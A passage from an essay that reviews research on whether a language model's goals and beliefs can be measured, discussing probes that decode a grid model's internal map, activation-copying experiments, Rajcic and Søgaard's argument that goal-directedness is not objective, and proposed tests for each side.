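The real grid explains the model's moves at least as well as the decoded one. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of all moves were right on the real grid and 82.5 per cent on the decoded grid. Arghal and colleagues also report how many of the moves that were wrong on the decoded grid were right on the real one, so we can estimate how many moves only one of the grids explains.

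| Grid size | Right on the real grid | Right on the decoded grid | Right only on the real grid | Right only on the decoded grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | about 9% | about 1% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | about 13% | about 13% |

On small grids, the decoded map explains very few moves that the real grid doesn't, and misses many more that the real grid explains. On the largest grids, the two are about equal. A map that showed what the model believed ought to explain the model's moves better than the real grid does.

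This may be partly because the probe makes mistakes. The researchers trained it to reproduce the real grid, since nobody has a record of the model's beliefs to train it on. When the probe puts the goal in the wrong square, the model may also place it there, or the probe may have misread the model. To allow for this, the researchers also counted a move as right if it was best for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. The decoded maps then explained more moves than the real grid. But considering ten possible positions also makes it easier for a bad move to count as right, and the comparison doesn't include a penalty for this.

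Some of the 57.9 per cent must also be luck, and Arghal and colleagues don't report how much to expect. If the goal is up and to the right on an open grid, two of the four moves are correct, so a random move would be correct half the time. In a maze without loops, only one direction leads to the goal, so a random move would be correct a quarter of the time. The reported percentages are higher than these rough figures, but some of the fall from 88.4 to 37.4 would be likely even if the model's moves were unrelated to the decoded map. A better comparison would be to choose other wrong moves at random and count how many are correct on the decoded map.

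Bad planning could also explain the mistakes. Suppose the model heads towards the goal without planning a way round the walls. Some of its moves will lead into dead ends on the real grid, but the same moves may look perfect on a decoded map with some of the walls missing. The model would then wrongly seem rational but misinformed.

The researchers also tested whether the information they had decoded affects what the model does. They took pairs of 7 by 7 grids on which the agent or the goal was in a different place, so that no move was right for both. They then copied the model's internal activity on one grid into its processing of the other. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts. Copying every layer at once did change it when they copied the activity at the text describing the grid or at the point just before the answer. Copying every layer is closer to giving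 the model a different grid than to editing one of its beliefs. So a probe can decode a map from one layer, but nobody has shown that the model uses that map to choose its moves.

The evidence for planning is a little more direct. Another probe used the model's internal activity to predict its next ten moves. It got the next move right 41.5 per cent of the time before the model had reasoned and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The probe predicted all of the first five moves correctly in at most 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with 0.1 per cent for guessing. Guessing is a weak baseline, since always predicting a straight line would also beat it.

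These results come from a single small model in one kind of task, with its reasoning set to "low". Even if the maps were perfect, they would show only what the model believed. A model told to stay away from the goal square would presumably also keep track of where the square was, so decoding the square's position doesn't show that the model wants to get there.

### Whether there is anything to measure

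Rajcic and Søgaard think better probes won't solve the problem, because goal-directedness isn't an objective property of a system. Part of their argument is about how finely to describe a goal. A mouse that runs towards a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. It may want to eat the cheese now or only to secure it for later. Each of these goals fits the same run through the maze. Experimenters could rule out some of these goals by trying other foods and mazes, but they could always divide the remaining ones more finely.

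Goal-directedness is harder to measure when other agents are involved. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice competing for the same cheese. Both can smell it, but neither knows where it is. One mouse sees its rival walk away from the smell. The rival may have a poor sense of smell, or it may be bluffing. To decide, the first mouse has to guess what its rival thinks, including what its rival thinks about it. An observer trying to measure either mouse's goal-directedness has the same difficulty, and the calculations quickly become too large to carry out.

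Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system doesn't help either, because systems can pursue the same goal through very different mechanisms. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, then trained other networks to tell from the raw weights which task each had learned. The second set of networks did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded in a network's weights. They also argue that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse that has learned to look for something yellow may be looking for cheese without representing it as cheese.

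Their experiment is weaker than the argument it supports. The networks were classifiers that sorted points into groups, and it's doubtful that they had goals in any sense. One method also failed to find a difference in the networks' raw weights, but that doesn't show there was none, since anyone could have told the networks apart by giving them some points to sort. Arghal and colleagues looked at a network's activity instead of its weights and could decode, at least roughly, where the goal square was.

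The argument about describing goals is harder to answer, but outcome devaluation suggests a reply. These experiments bear on whether a rat wants grain pellets in particular or just any food, a question that may seem to have no objective answer. When experimenters let a rat eat its fill of one food, it works less for that food than for the other. This is good evidence that it distinguishes the two. No experiment can settle every question about what the rat wants, but that doesn't mean none of them has an objective answer.

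A defender of measurement could also accept that every measure depends on a model but deny that this makes the result arbitrary. Observers choose which question to ask when they choose a model, but whether its predictions come true depends on the system's behaviour. This is roughly what Dennett meant by calling such patterns real. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to treating the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions clearly. Their argument is therefore most effective against someone who reports a single number as a system's goal-directedness without saying which goals and beliefs it takes into account.

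They would prefer to study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with many agents, which could show whether a system persists when something gets in its way. But if a simulated mouse walked away from the cheese, an observer would still have to decide whether the mouse was bluffing.

### What would count for each side

Researchers could run a sharper test if they had better control over a model's internal states. Suppose they could add a wall to the grid model's internal map without changing the text it reads. A model that plans efficiently on its own map should then go round that wall, even though it isn't in the actual grid. If models generally took the best route on whatever internal map researchers gave them, and systems without goals did not, this would be strong evidence for tying goals to efficiency relative to beliefs.

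Those who want to separate goal pursuit from efficiency would need a system that has a clear goal but pursues it badly even given its own beliefs. Researchers might find a state in a model that represents its destination, and see the model head for the new destination every time they change that state. If the model still took routes that were poor according to its own map, it would have a clear goal but perform badly. A defender of efficiency could answer that the model still did better than a random walker. But if two such models responded equally reliably to the change and one took much worse routes, it would be hard to say that the destination was less of a goal for that model.

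The strongest result for the sceptics would be two ways of decoding the same model that disagree about its goal. One might attribute to the model a goal of reaching the goal square and false beliefs about the walls, while the other attributes accurate beliefs about the walls and a goal of reaching some other square. If both correctly predicted the effect of every change that researchers made inside the model, looking inside would have revealed no more about its goal than watching its behaviour. If only one did, there would be good reason to think it had identified the model's goal.
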